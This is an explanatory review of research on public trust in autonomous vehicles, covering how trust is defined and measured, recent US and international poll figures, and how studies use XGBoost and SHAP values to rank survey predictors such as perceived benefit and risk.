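# Human trust in autonomous vehicles: which human factors predict it, and how survey and experimental evidence compare

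## What does it mean to trust an autonomous vehicle, and how is trust measured?

Trust in autonomous vehicles is a topic in human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people deal with machines. An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within a defined area or set of conditions. People differ a great deal in how willing they are to ride in one. Researchers look for the reasons in the person (age, personality, knowledge, beliefs about what could go wrong) and in the car, the road and the weather. Some AVs already work as taxis, called robotaxis, and the company Waymo offers rides in them in eleven cities, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else*.

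Much of the research uses questionnaires. In *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020) asked 1,175 people in the United States 24 questions and trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each person would trust an autonomous vehicle. Other researchers run experiments, in which they change something about the car or the drive and measure whether trust changes. Survey and experimental results are hard to compare because "trust" and even "autonomous vehicle" mean different things in different studies.

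### Autonomous vehicles and driver assistance

Driver assistance means features such as lane keeping or adaptive cruise control that help a human who remains responsible for driving. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 4, it does all the driving within set conditions, as a robotaxi does, and at Level 5 it would do so everywhere. A person can reasonably trust a lane-keeping system while watching the road and still refuse to ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

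Many people confuse partial automation (Level 2) with full automation. In the American survey behind JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 58% of consumers correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024, so about four in ten may have the wrong kind of car in mind when a survey asks about self-driving. The confusion matters because attitudes to the two have moved in different directions. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues' *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' preferences shifted toward Level 2 over those years, while their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell.

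Researchers also sometimes treat trust in driver assistance as evidence of trust in AVs. In their review of how knowledge affects trust in AVs, Ayoub and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that drivers with driver assistance in their own cars were 68% more likely to trust those features than drivers without it. The same might be true of AVs, but that would need separate evidence.

### Trust and its layers

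Ayoub and colleagues adopt Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an agent (here, the car) will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because a passenger who knew for certain how the car would behave would not need to trust it, and one who had nothing to lose would take no risk in trusting it. Someone watching a robotaxi from a café window may well have an opinion of it, but they are not in a position to trust it in this sense.

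Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the vehicle can do, so more trust is not necessarily better. A passenger who refuses to ride in a car that drives safely trusts it too little, and a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system trusts it far too much.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers, a division researchers still use. One layer, dispositional trust, comes from a person's lasting tendencies. Suppose two friends who have never seen a robotaxi hear that the service is coming to their city. One installs the app that evening, while the other, who also avoids self-checkout tills, decides not to use it. They have the same information and no experience with robotaxis, so the difference comes from their dispositional trust.

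Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. A passenger who reads a book on a dry, slow street may grip the door handle when the same car turns onto an icy road. A national survey of 666 US adults in April 2026, which Neiss describes in *Future of Transportation*, found that respondents were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable in snow or ice.

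Learned trust comes from knowledge or experience of the system. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of US adults with experience of a driverless car felt extremely or very comfortable about riding in one. Among adults without that experience, only 5% did.

Few Americans ride in driverless cars, though estimates vary. Pew Research Center (2026) put the share at 5%. Transport researchers Batur and Pendyala put it at about 7%, based on a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, and Gizmodo cites a Gallup figure of about 10%. Some of the variation may come from wording, since Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had taken a single trip could reasonably answer no. On any of these estimates, roughly 90% or more of Americans who answer a question about AVs are describing a car they have only imagined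 or read about.

For that reason, Ayoub and colleagues say they measure "dispositional and initial learned trust", meaning the trust people have before any ride. They class items on knowledge and experience as initial learned trust and all other items as dispositional. This classification is doubtful because the other items include how risky and how beneficial people think AVs are. A belief about the risk of a particular technology can change with one news story, so it is hardly a lasting tendency of the person.

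### Trust, intention and reliance

Trust is an attitude, but studies often measure intention to use, acceptance or reliance instead. Intention to use is a plan or willingness to use the technology. In the Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% of 1,542 US adults said they would be "not very" or "not at all" likely to try a service such as Waymo. Acceptance is a looser term for willingness to adopt the technology, and researchers commonly measure it through intention. Reliance is behaviour, such as riding in the car or leaving it in control.

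People can be more willing to use an autonomous vehicle (AV) without trusting it more. In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed 202 people examples of driving behaviour, cabin interiors and screen designs, and had them rate how typical each was of its intended style. People who gave higher typicality ratings also reported a stronger intention to use AVs and more confidence that they could manage one, but they did not report more trust. A researcher who used intention to measure trust would have wrongly concluded that these people trusted AVs more.

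Something similar seems to have happened to Waymo. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026, while the share who would consider using it, roughly speaking, grew faster. One plausible reason is that more people now live where they can order a ride.

Beliefs about safety are a separate measure. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US adult citizens, 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 11% thought a driverless car was. Comfort does not simply follow from these beliefs. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, even though they tended to expect the cars to eventually be as safe as human-driven ones.

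Reliance can differ from trust. A person may take a robotaxi they distrust because it is midnight and no other car is available, or trust autonomous vehicles but never ride in one because none operate nearby. How closely behaviour follows reported trust is therefore a separate empirical question.

### Four ways to measure trust

The simplest method is to ask a single question. Ayoub and colleagues used "In general, how much would you trust an autonomous vehicle", with answers from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They recruited participants online, paid them $0.20 each, and kept 1,054 after excluding those who gave nonsensical answers.

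People who have little trust in driverless vehicles in general may still be comfortable in one under certain conditions. In August 2025, YouGov found that 74% of 1,002 US adults had little or no trust in driverless taxis. Asked about conditions, 53% of the same people said they would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances, 29% would be comfortable only in good weather, and 11% would be comfortable in any conditions, which leaves about 7% unsure. Even if everyone in the "never" and "unsure" groups had little or no trust, they would account for only 60 of the 74 percentage points. So at least 14% of the sample had little or no trust in driverless taxis but would still be comfortable in one in good weather.

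A single answer is also noisy. A person might tick 4 today and 5 tomorrow, and with one question the researcher cannot tell this variation from a real difference between people. Averaging several questions reduces the noise. If any two questions correlate at r, the average of k questions has a reliability (the share of its variation that is not noise) of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r were 0.4, for example, one question would have a reliability of 0.4, five would have 0.77, and nineteen would have 0.93. Low reliability also limits prediction, because a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. For a reliability of 0.4 that limit is 0.63, so even a factor that determined trust completely would look like a middling predictor.

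A standard way to measure trust is to combine answers to several questions into one score. Körber's (2018) scale, as Ayoub and colleagues describe it, has 19 items on matters such as reliability, understandability, familiarity and a person's general propensity to trust. An older scale, by Jian and colleagues (2000), grew out of a study of whether trust and distrust are opposites. Long scales can overlap with the factors used to predict trust. For example, other researchers treat familiarity and propensity to trust as causes of trust. If the trust score includes a question about familiarity, people who know autonomous vehicles well will score higher partly because of that question, and familiarity will look like a better predictor than it is.

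When participants rate their trust after a specific drive, they judge a particular car and situation and don't have to imagine them. These ratings are therefore well suited to measuring situational and learned trust. However, most such drives take place in simulators or on video, where nobody can get hurt, and this removes much of the vulnerability that is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. The rating may also reflect the last event more than the whole drive.

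Finally, researchers can watch what people do, such as whether they brake, take the wheel or look up from their phones. This avoids relying on what people say, which may differ from what they do, but researchers then have to guess why people acted as they did. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a defensive driving style tended to make people press the accelerator and an aggressive style tended to make them brake. Both count as interventions. Braking looks like distrust, but the people who accelerated may have just found the car too slow.

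The label "behavioral" also needs checking. Ayoub and colleagues use it for questions about whether participants would let a child of various ages ride alone in an autonomous system. No child actually did so in the study, so the answers are hypothetical intentions.

### How much do people trust AVs now?

The most recent international figures measure comfort. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. People can be uneasy for reasons other than how the car drives. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. That headline refers to the whole world, but the survey covered only eight countries.

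*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, not including Britain. On average, 57% were uncomfortable with the idea of a driverless car. People in the Philippines were among the most uncomfortable, while people in Japan and South Korea were more at ease. The interviews ran from late 2022 to early 2026 (2024 in the United States), so the data are older than the October 2026 publication date suggests. The most useful result here is that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation across the survey's three questions on AI. The rest was between people in the same country.

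In the United States the direction of travel is unclear. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, a Scripps News report from October, describes a public that may be warming up, while JD Power had found confidence stalled in June. In 2025, AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* had 13% of Americans trusting the technology, up from 9% a year before. The level depends heavily on the question:

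| Poll | Sample | What people rated | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable | 71% not too or not at all |
| YouGov | 1,002 US adults, August 2025 | Trust in a driverless taxi | 22% a great deal or a fair amount | 74% little or none |
| AAA Idaho | US, 2025 | Trust in, or fear of, a self-driving car | 13% would trust it | About 60% would be afraid |
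| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults, 29 countries, 2022–2026 | Comfort in a driverless car, 0 to 10 | Scores of 7 to 10 | 57% (scores of 0 to 3) |

The favourable share in the three American polls ranges from 7% to 22%, but this range is not evidence of a change in opinion. Bishop's 7% excludes a further 16% who were "somewhat comfortable", and including them gives 23%, close to YouGov's 22%. A clear majority is wary in all three polls, but they cannot support a more precise claim about the level of trust.

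### Surveys and experiments

A survey measures differences between people, while an experiment changes something and measures the effect. Chance cannot explain the 35-point gap between the 40% and 5% in Bishop's report. Riders make up about 5% of the sample, or some 250 people, so the 40% could be off by only six or seven points. But the survey cannot show how much of the gap the rides caused. Some of it must have existed beforehand, because people who were already comfortable are more likely to order a robotaxi. Living in a city with a service and following technology closely could also raise both riding and comfort.

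To separate these, a researcher would take people who had never ridden, give a randomly chosen half a ride, and compare the two groups. Random choice makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their earlier comfort, so a difference beyond chance is the effect of the ride. Showing people something does not by itself make a study an experiment in this sense. Pan and colleagues showed all their participants the same eight stimuli and related differences in their answers to one another, and they could not establish whether the sense of control comes before trust or after it.

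The two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose snow lowers everyone's trust by two points on a seven-point scale. An experiment that varied the weather would find a large effect, but a survey about AVs "in general" would not detect it, because snow does not explain why some respondents trust AVs more than others. Conversely, age may predict trust in a survey, but an experimenter cannot assign participants an age.

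## How does machine learning turn survey answers into a ranking of factors?

A survey produces a table with one row per person and one column per question. Ayoub and colleagues had 1,054 usable rows and 23 columns of possible predictors, plus the trust answer. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 1,457 young adults, nearly all with ties to one large American university, and used 130 predictors. Both teams trained a model to predict trust from the other answers, then ranked those answers by how much each contributed to the model's predictions. The ranking describes the model, so it is useful only if the model predicts well.

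### Preparing the answers

Researchers start by coding the answers as numbers. Ayoub and colleagues used seven-point ratings, which were already numbers, and coded no as 0 and yes as 1. Items where agreement indicates less trust need reversing. For example, Kaufman and colleagues' trust score combines ten statements, two of which claim that AVs would be dangerous. Strong agreement with either one scores 5 on their five-point scale, and subtracting that from 6 turns it into a 1.

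Next, researchers drop predictors that nearly repeat one another. If a survey asks both how scared and how nervous people feel when driving, a model can use either answer, and which one ranks higher may be largely a matter of chance. Ayoub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between these two answers (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.88 between age and years of driving. They dropped nervousness and age, so years of driving also stands in for age in their ranking, and the two cannot be separated.

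Kaufman and colleagues had many more questions and used two filters. The first was the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors jointly account for. Their cut-off of 10 corresponds to an R² of 0.9. The second was Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of its weights, so that weak predictors end up with a weight of exactly zero and drop out. They then condensed the remaining 130 predictors into ten weighted combinations using linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding combinations that separate groups. (With two groups the standard version yields only one combination, so the figure of ten is puzzling.)

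Both teams also split people into high and low trust. Ayoub and colleagues counted answers of 5 to 7 as trust (624 people) and 1 to 3 as distrust (430 people). These groups add up to the whole sample, so it is unclear what happened to anyone who answered 4. Kaufman and colleagues split their ten-item score at its middle value, which put 44.5% of people in the high group. Splitting simplifies the prediction task but loses information, because it treats a 5 the same as a 7 and puts people with nearly equal scores in opposite groups if they fall on either side of the line.

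### Training and testing

A flexible model can score almost perfectly on its own training data by, in effect, storing everyone's answers, so a fair test needs people who weren't in that data. Ayoub and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. In this method, researchers divide the sample into ten parts, here of about 105 people each, then train the model on nine parts and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the results. Kaufman and colleagues used five folds, so they trained each model on about 1,166 people and tested it on the other 291 or so. Any step that uses the trust scores, including choosing the predictors, should use only the training data, because otherwise information about the test group leaks into the model.

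Unequal group sizes are another problem, because a model can do fairly well just by favouring the larger group. Kaufman and colleagues evened out their training data with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial members of the smaller group by blending the answers of real members who resemble each other. The test data still contained only real people's answers.

### From one equation to hundreds of trees

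Logistic regression is the simplest model that both teams tried. It gives each predictor one weight and adds everything up:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the answers and the b's are the weights. The sum z is the log odds of trust, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of trust. A z of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a z of 1.59 means 83%. One extra point of perceived benefit adds the same amount to z whether the rating rises from 1 to 2 or from 6 to 7, and whatever else the person answered.

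A decision tree, which is a chain of yes/no tests, drops this restriction. A small tree might first separate people who rated the benefit of AVs at 5 or more from everyone else, then divide the first group by perceived risk and the second by whether they have ridden in an AV. Each person ends up in one final group, called a leaf, and the prediction is the share of people in that leaf who trust AVs. To grow the tree, the algorithm tries every predictor and every cut-off, keeps the split that best separates high from low trust, and repeats this within each branch. A single tree is unstable because a few different respondents can change the first split and therefore everything below it.

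A random forest combines many trees to get around this. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a new random sample of the training data, which leaves out about a third of the people each time, and considered only a few randomly chosen predictors at each split. The trees then vote. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most ρ̄(1 − s²)/s², where s is the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the wrong one, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees. Making the trees more different from one another can therefore improve the forest even if each tree becomes slightly worse, because mistakes they don't share tend to cancel out. On one diabetes dataset, single trees misclassified 33.1% of cases and the forest 24.2%.

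XGBoost, introduced by Chen and Guestrin (2016), builds its trees in sequence. Each new tree corrects the errors that remain, and the final prediction is the sum of the scores from all the trees. The score of a leaf is −G/(H + λ), where λ is a penalty that keeps scores small. For a yes/no outcome, G is the sum of p − y over the people in the leaf, and H is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is a person's current predicted probability of a yes and y is their actual outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

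Suppose ten people land in a leaf, the model currently gives each a probability of 0.5, and eight of them trust AVs. Then G = 5 − 8 = −3 and H = 2.5, and with λ = 1 the leaf's value is 3/3.5, or about 0.86 in log odds. The algorithm adds only a fraction of this, perhaps a tenth, so later trees can refine the result. A further penalty on each leaf limits how many leaves a tree grows.

Tree models can also rank factors more sensibly than linear models. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. Once the relationship was moderately curved, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant predictors. This may not matter much for trust, since logistic regression came within two and a half percentage points of the best tree model in both surveys.

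### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a test group has 60 high-trust and 40 low-trust people. The model labels 65 people as high-trust, and 54 of them are. The other 11 are low-trust, so the model labels 29 of the 40 low-trust people correctly.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all people with the right label | 83/100 = 83% |
| Recall | Share of high-trust people whom the model labels high | 54/60 = 90% |
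| Precision | Share of people with a "high" label who really are high | 54/65 = 83% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share right among high-trust and among low-trust people | (90% + 72.5%)/2 = 81% |

A useless model that labelled everyone "high" would have an accuracy of 60% here but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The same approach would have an accuracy of 59% in Ayoub and colleagues' sample. Ayoub and colleagues report plain accuracy, while Kaufman and colleagues report balanced accuracy, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

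All five measures depend on the cut-off between "high" and "low" trust, which is usually a predicted probability of 0.5. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of low-trust people whom the model wrongly labels high, across all possible cut-offs. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen high-trust person gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen low-trust person. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

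### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Both teams' models contain several hundred trees, too many to rank the factors by reading them, so the teams used a method called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 game theory method for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP treats each of a person's answers as a player, and the difference between the prediction for that person and the average prediction as the payout.

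The difficulty is that an answer's contribution depends on which other answers are already available. Shapley's solution is to average over all the possibilities:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for predictor i, and n is the number of predictors. The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the answers in S are available, so the second bracket is the change in that prediction when answer i is added. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the answers in S come before i when all n answers are added one at a time in random order. There are |S|! ways to order the answers before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it, and n! orders in all.

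Take an invented respondent and three predictors: Benefit (B), Risk (R) and Experience (E). With no answers available, the model's predicted probability of trust is 0.50. With one answer it is 0.70 (B), 0.60 (R) or 0.55 (E). With two it is 0.80 (B and R), 0.72 (B and E) or 0.64 (R and E), and with all three it is 0.83. The credit for Benefit is then:

| Answers already available | Without B | With B | Change | Weight | Weight × change |
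|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.0667 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1/6 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 1/6 | 0.0283 |
| R and E | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1/3 | 0.0633 |

The last column adds up to about 0.192. The same steps give 0.102 for Risk and 0.037 for Experience. The three values sum to 0.33, the difference between the full prediction and the baseline (0.83 − 0.50).

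Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that a missing input gets no credit. The second, consistency, means that an answer's credit cannot fall if the model changes so that the answer contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Some older importance measures lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which a model changes to rely more on a predictor, but measures such as the number of splits that use that predictor go down.

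Most models cannot handle a blank answer, so researchers have to estimate v(S) by averaging over values the missing answers might have taken. A common shortcut treats the predictors as independent, which can bring impossible people into the average, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists dependence between predictors among the things that lead to wrong conclusions.

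The other complication is that 130 predictors can form about 10³⁹ sets. For tree models, the algorithm in the 2018 paper solves this by tracking all the sets at once as it moves down the branches. It can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees and 100 predictors in 0.08 seconds.

### From individual credits to a ranking

Each SHAP value applies to one person, and the same predictor can raise the prediction for one person and lower it for another. If Benefit adds 0.19 for one person and subtracts 0.25 for another, the plain average is close to zero even though the answer affected both predictions. Researchers therefore ignore the signs and average the sizes, which gives 0.22. They rank the predictors by this average, called the mean absolute SHAP value. Kaufman and colleagues calculated it separately in each of their five folds and averaged the results, because some predictors' ranks changed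 from fold to fold. Ayoub and colleagues' values are in log odds, so they do not translate into percentage points as simply as those in the example.

Ranking by the average tends to put predictors that have a small effect on everyone above those that have a large effect on a few people. Suppose one answer shifts every prediction by 0.05, while another shifts only 4% of predictions, but by 0.50. The first ranks higher because its mean is 0.05 and the second's is 0.02, although the second has ten times the effect on the predictions it changes. According to SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot*, users can find predictors like the second by sorting by the largest absolute value instead.

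A beeswarm plot shows how a predictor's SHAP values vary from person to person, which an average can't show. Each predictor has a row with one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is that person's SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low answer to red for a high one. If the red dots in the Benefit row lie on the right, high ratings of benefit go with predictions of high trust. Red dots on the left of the Risk row would link high ratings of risk to predictions of low trust. A long thin tail of dots indicates that the predictor has a large effect on the predictions for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues found such tails for many medical measurements in their data on deaths.

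### Interactions

Sometimes the effect of one answer depends on another. In the worked example, Benefit alone adds 0.20 to the baseline and Experience alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.22, which is 0.03 less than the sum. When the Risk answer is already available, the shortfall is 0.01. The interaction value summarises these gaps. The formula from Lundberg and colleagues is:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

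With three predictors, both gaps get a weight of 1/4, so the interaction value for Experience and Benefit is (−0.03 − 0.01)/4 = −0.01. The 2 in the weight formula's denominator splits the joint effect equally between the pair, so the whole effect is −0.02. Subtracting a predictor's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect. Experience has no net interaction with Risk, so its main effect is 0.037 − (−0.01) = 0.047. Its SHAP value is smaller because, for this respondent, some of what Experience adds overlaps with what Benefit adds.

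### Ablation

Ablation means retraining the model without a group of predictors and measuring how much accuracy falls. Kaufman and colleagues ran two ablations, training one model on only the questions about risks and benefits and another on everything except those questions.

Ablation and SHAP can give different results because they measure different things. A SHAP value describes how a survey answer moved a prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, so the worked example didn't depend on whether the respondent really trusted AVs. Ablation measures the model's performance, which requires knowing whether respondents really trusted AVs. It also needs data that wasn't used in training, as mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* advises for performance-based methods in general.

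Retraining a model without one predictor also lets the others compensate for its absence. Suppose Ayoub and colleagues had kept both fear and nervousness. The two could have had a fair amount of SHAP importance combined, yet dropping either one would have reduced accuracy very little, because the other carries nearly the same information. Dropping both would show how much the pair contributes to accuracy. It therefore makes sense to remove whole groups of related questions, as Kaufman and colleagues did.

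*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) relates Shapley values to conditional independence, which holds when a predictor adds no information about the outcome once certain others are known. Such a predictor can still have a nonzero SHAP value, because in some of the orders in which predictors are added, it is added before the answers that make it redundant.

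### What a high rank means

An answer ranks high when the model relies heavily on it to distinguish high-trust people from low-trust people, but changing that answer would not necessarily change anyone's trust.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, show that a factor can rank high in a predictive model without affecting the outcome. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true causes. Then they trained an XGBoost model and ranked its predictors with SHAP. Advertising spending ranked in the top three, although they had set its effect on renewal to zero. In the simulation, the company spent more on advertising to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade. Both groups were more likely to renew anyway, so advertising spending helped predict renewal because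 it reflected both usage and upgrades.

Another predictor, the number of bugs a customer reported, was associated with *more* renewals. Customers who badly needed the product used it more, so they reported more bugs, and they also renewed more often. The model had no data on need, so bug reports served as a proxy for it. By contrast, the model's estimate of the economy's effect was about right, because the state of the economy was unrelated to the other causes.

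Perceived benefit could rank high as a predictor of trust in AVs because believing in the benefits makes people trust the cars. It could also rank high because people who already trust the cars readily believe that they prevent crashes, or because general enthusiasm for technology raises both answers. The model could predict equally well in all three cases, and the SHAP values could look the same. But a campaign about the benefits of AVs would raise trust only in the first case. Molnar and colleagues list unjustified causal interpretation as a pitfall for reasons like this.

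Statistical adjustment can help show whether a predictor affects an outcome when researchers have measured everything that influences both. Dillon and colleagues used one such method, double machine learning, and it correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. Adjustment helps much less when the same person reports both opinions in one questionnaire, since either opinion could have shaped the other. To find out whether a belief about benefits raises trust, researchers would need a randomised experiment that changes the belief.

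## Which factors predict trust in surveys of the general public?

In the American survey by Ayoub and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AVs was how beneficial people thought it was to use one, followed by how risky they thought it was. Gender, education and years of driving mattered much less. The team finished the study by December 2020, before robotaxi services were widespread, and presented the combination of XGBoost and SHAP as a new way to study trust in AVs. Other researchers have since run similar analyses on surveys from the United States, Bahrain and India, but several of them predicted acceptance, approval or understanding instead of trust, so those rankings do not show which factors best predict trust.

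### The sample and the questions

Ayoub and colleagues recruited 1,175 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They excluded 121 people who gave implausible answers (such as too many years of driving for their age), repeated one pattern of answers throughout, or finished too quickly. The remaining 1,054 were fairly young and well educated. About 38% were aged 25 to 34 and 64% had at least a bachelor's degree, while only 6% were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of US adults.

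The 23 possible predictors fall into six groups. "High" in this table means a rating of 5 or more out of 7.

| Group | Questions | Some of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gender, age, education, driving licence, years of driving, driving days per week | 47.5% were women |
| Knowledge | Eagerness to adopt new technology, knowledge of AVs, having heard of AV accidents | 75% high eagerness, 51% high knowledge, 76% had heard of accidents |
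| Experience | Experience with driver assistance, ever having been in an AV | 46% high experience, 23% had been in an AV |
| Beliefs about AVs | How risky and how beneficial it is to use one | 57% high risk, 71% high benefit |
| Letting others ride alone | A child under 5, aged 6 to 12, or aged 13 to 17; an adult | 89% would not let a child under 13, 70% would not let a teenager, 86% would let an adult |
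| Feelings while driving | Control, excitement, enjoyment, stress, fear, nervousness | 91% high control, 51% high excitement |

Since 71% rated the benefit high and 57% rated the risk high, at least 28% rated both high. Benefit and risk are therefore partly separate opinions, and each can add information to a model. The questions about feelings concern driving an ordinary car, because few people had experience of AVs. "Excitement" in the ranking therefore means excitement about driving, not about AVs.

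About 23% of participants, or some 240 people, said they had been in an autonomous vehicle. This is hard to believe, since surveys in 2026 put the share of Americans who ride in driverless cars at only 5 to 10%. Few cities had any service when the participants were surveyed, so even if Mechanical Turk workers are unusually keen on technology, that can hardly explain so large a gap. Many of those who said yes were probably thinking of a car with driver assistance, and some may have ticked "yes" without reading the question.

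### How well the models predicted trust

Ayoub and colleagues compared XGBoost with five other methods. Naïve Bayes treats each answer as separate evidence for or against trust, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) fits the straight boundary that best separates the two groups. The last row gives the baseline score from labelling everyone as trusting.

| Model | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Precision | Recall | F1 |
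|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.5% | 0.92 | 82.5% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Linear SVM | 84.4% | 0.91 | 82.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Decision tree | 83.5% | 0.87 | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Logistic regression | 83.1% | 0.90 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Random forest | 83.1% | 0.90 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Naïve Bayes | 81.6% | 0.90 | 81.2% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Always "trust" | 59.2% | 0.50 | 59.2% | 100% | 74.4% |

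All six models clearly beat guessing, so the survey answers contain a lot of information about who trusts AVs. The evidence that some models are better than others is much weaker. XGBoost classified only about 25 more people correctly than logistic regression did, and with a sample of 1,054, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The team also chose the XGBoost settings that gave the highest cross-validated accuracy, which tends to make the reported score slightly too high.

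The recall figures, where XGBoost's lead over logistic regression looks larger at nine points, probably don't measure the same thing for both models. If logistic regression's precision and recall described only the 624 trusting people, they would imply an accuracy of about 79%, not 83.1%. They match the 83.1% almost exactly if they are averages over the trusting and distrusting groups. XGBoost's recall of 91.6% cannot be such an average, because that would require an accuracy of about 90% or more.

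The 624 "trust" and 430 "distrust" answers include no neutral group, and how impressive these scores are depends on how the team handled neutral people. If the team removed them before counting, the task was easier than predicting trust in the full public, since people in the middle are the hardest to classify. If it added them to the distrust group, the model was separating people who trust AVs from everyone else, including the undecided.

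### Benefit and risk come first

The top five predictors by mean absolute SHAP value were perceived benefit, perceived risk, excitement about driving, knowledge of AVs and eagerness to adopt new technology. At the extremes, a low benefit rating lowered the log odds of trust by almost 2.5, and a high one raised them by almost 2. For someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of trusting AVs, those shifts would change the chance to about 8% and 88%, respectively.

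Ayoub and colleagues also separated each predictor's main effect from its interactions and added up the sizes of its main effects across all participants. Dividing each total by the 1,054 participants gives an average per person.

| Predictor | Summed main effect | Average per person (log odds) | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 946 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Risk | 543 | 0.52 | −0.37 |
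| Knowledge of AVs | 266 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Eagerness to adopt technology | 235 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Excitement about driving | 233 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Years of driving | 191 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

Benefit has a slightly larger main effect than the bottom four predictors combined. Its average shift of 0.90 would raise a person's chance of trust from 50% to 71%, while the average shift for years of driving would raise it to less than 55%. Benefit ranks first and risk second, both by large enough margins that a few changed answers would be unlikely to displace either.

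The ranking of the predictors below risk is much less certain. Excitement ranks third by SHAP value but fifth by main effect, because a SHAP value also includes the predictor's interactions. Knowledge and eagerness also correlate more strongly with trust than excitement does. These results suggest that excitement, knowledge and eagerness matter about equally.

People who find driving exciting trust AVs more, which is also odd because they would presumably give up the most enjoyment by letting the car drive. By contrast, Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier research in which people less passionate about driving were more inclined to use AVs. They suggest that strong emotions may lead some excited drivers to trust AVs too much. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost anything, which would link excitement to trust even if neither affected the other.

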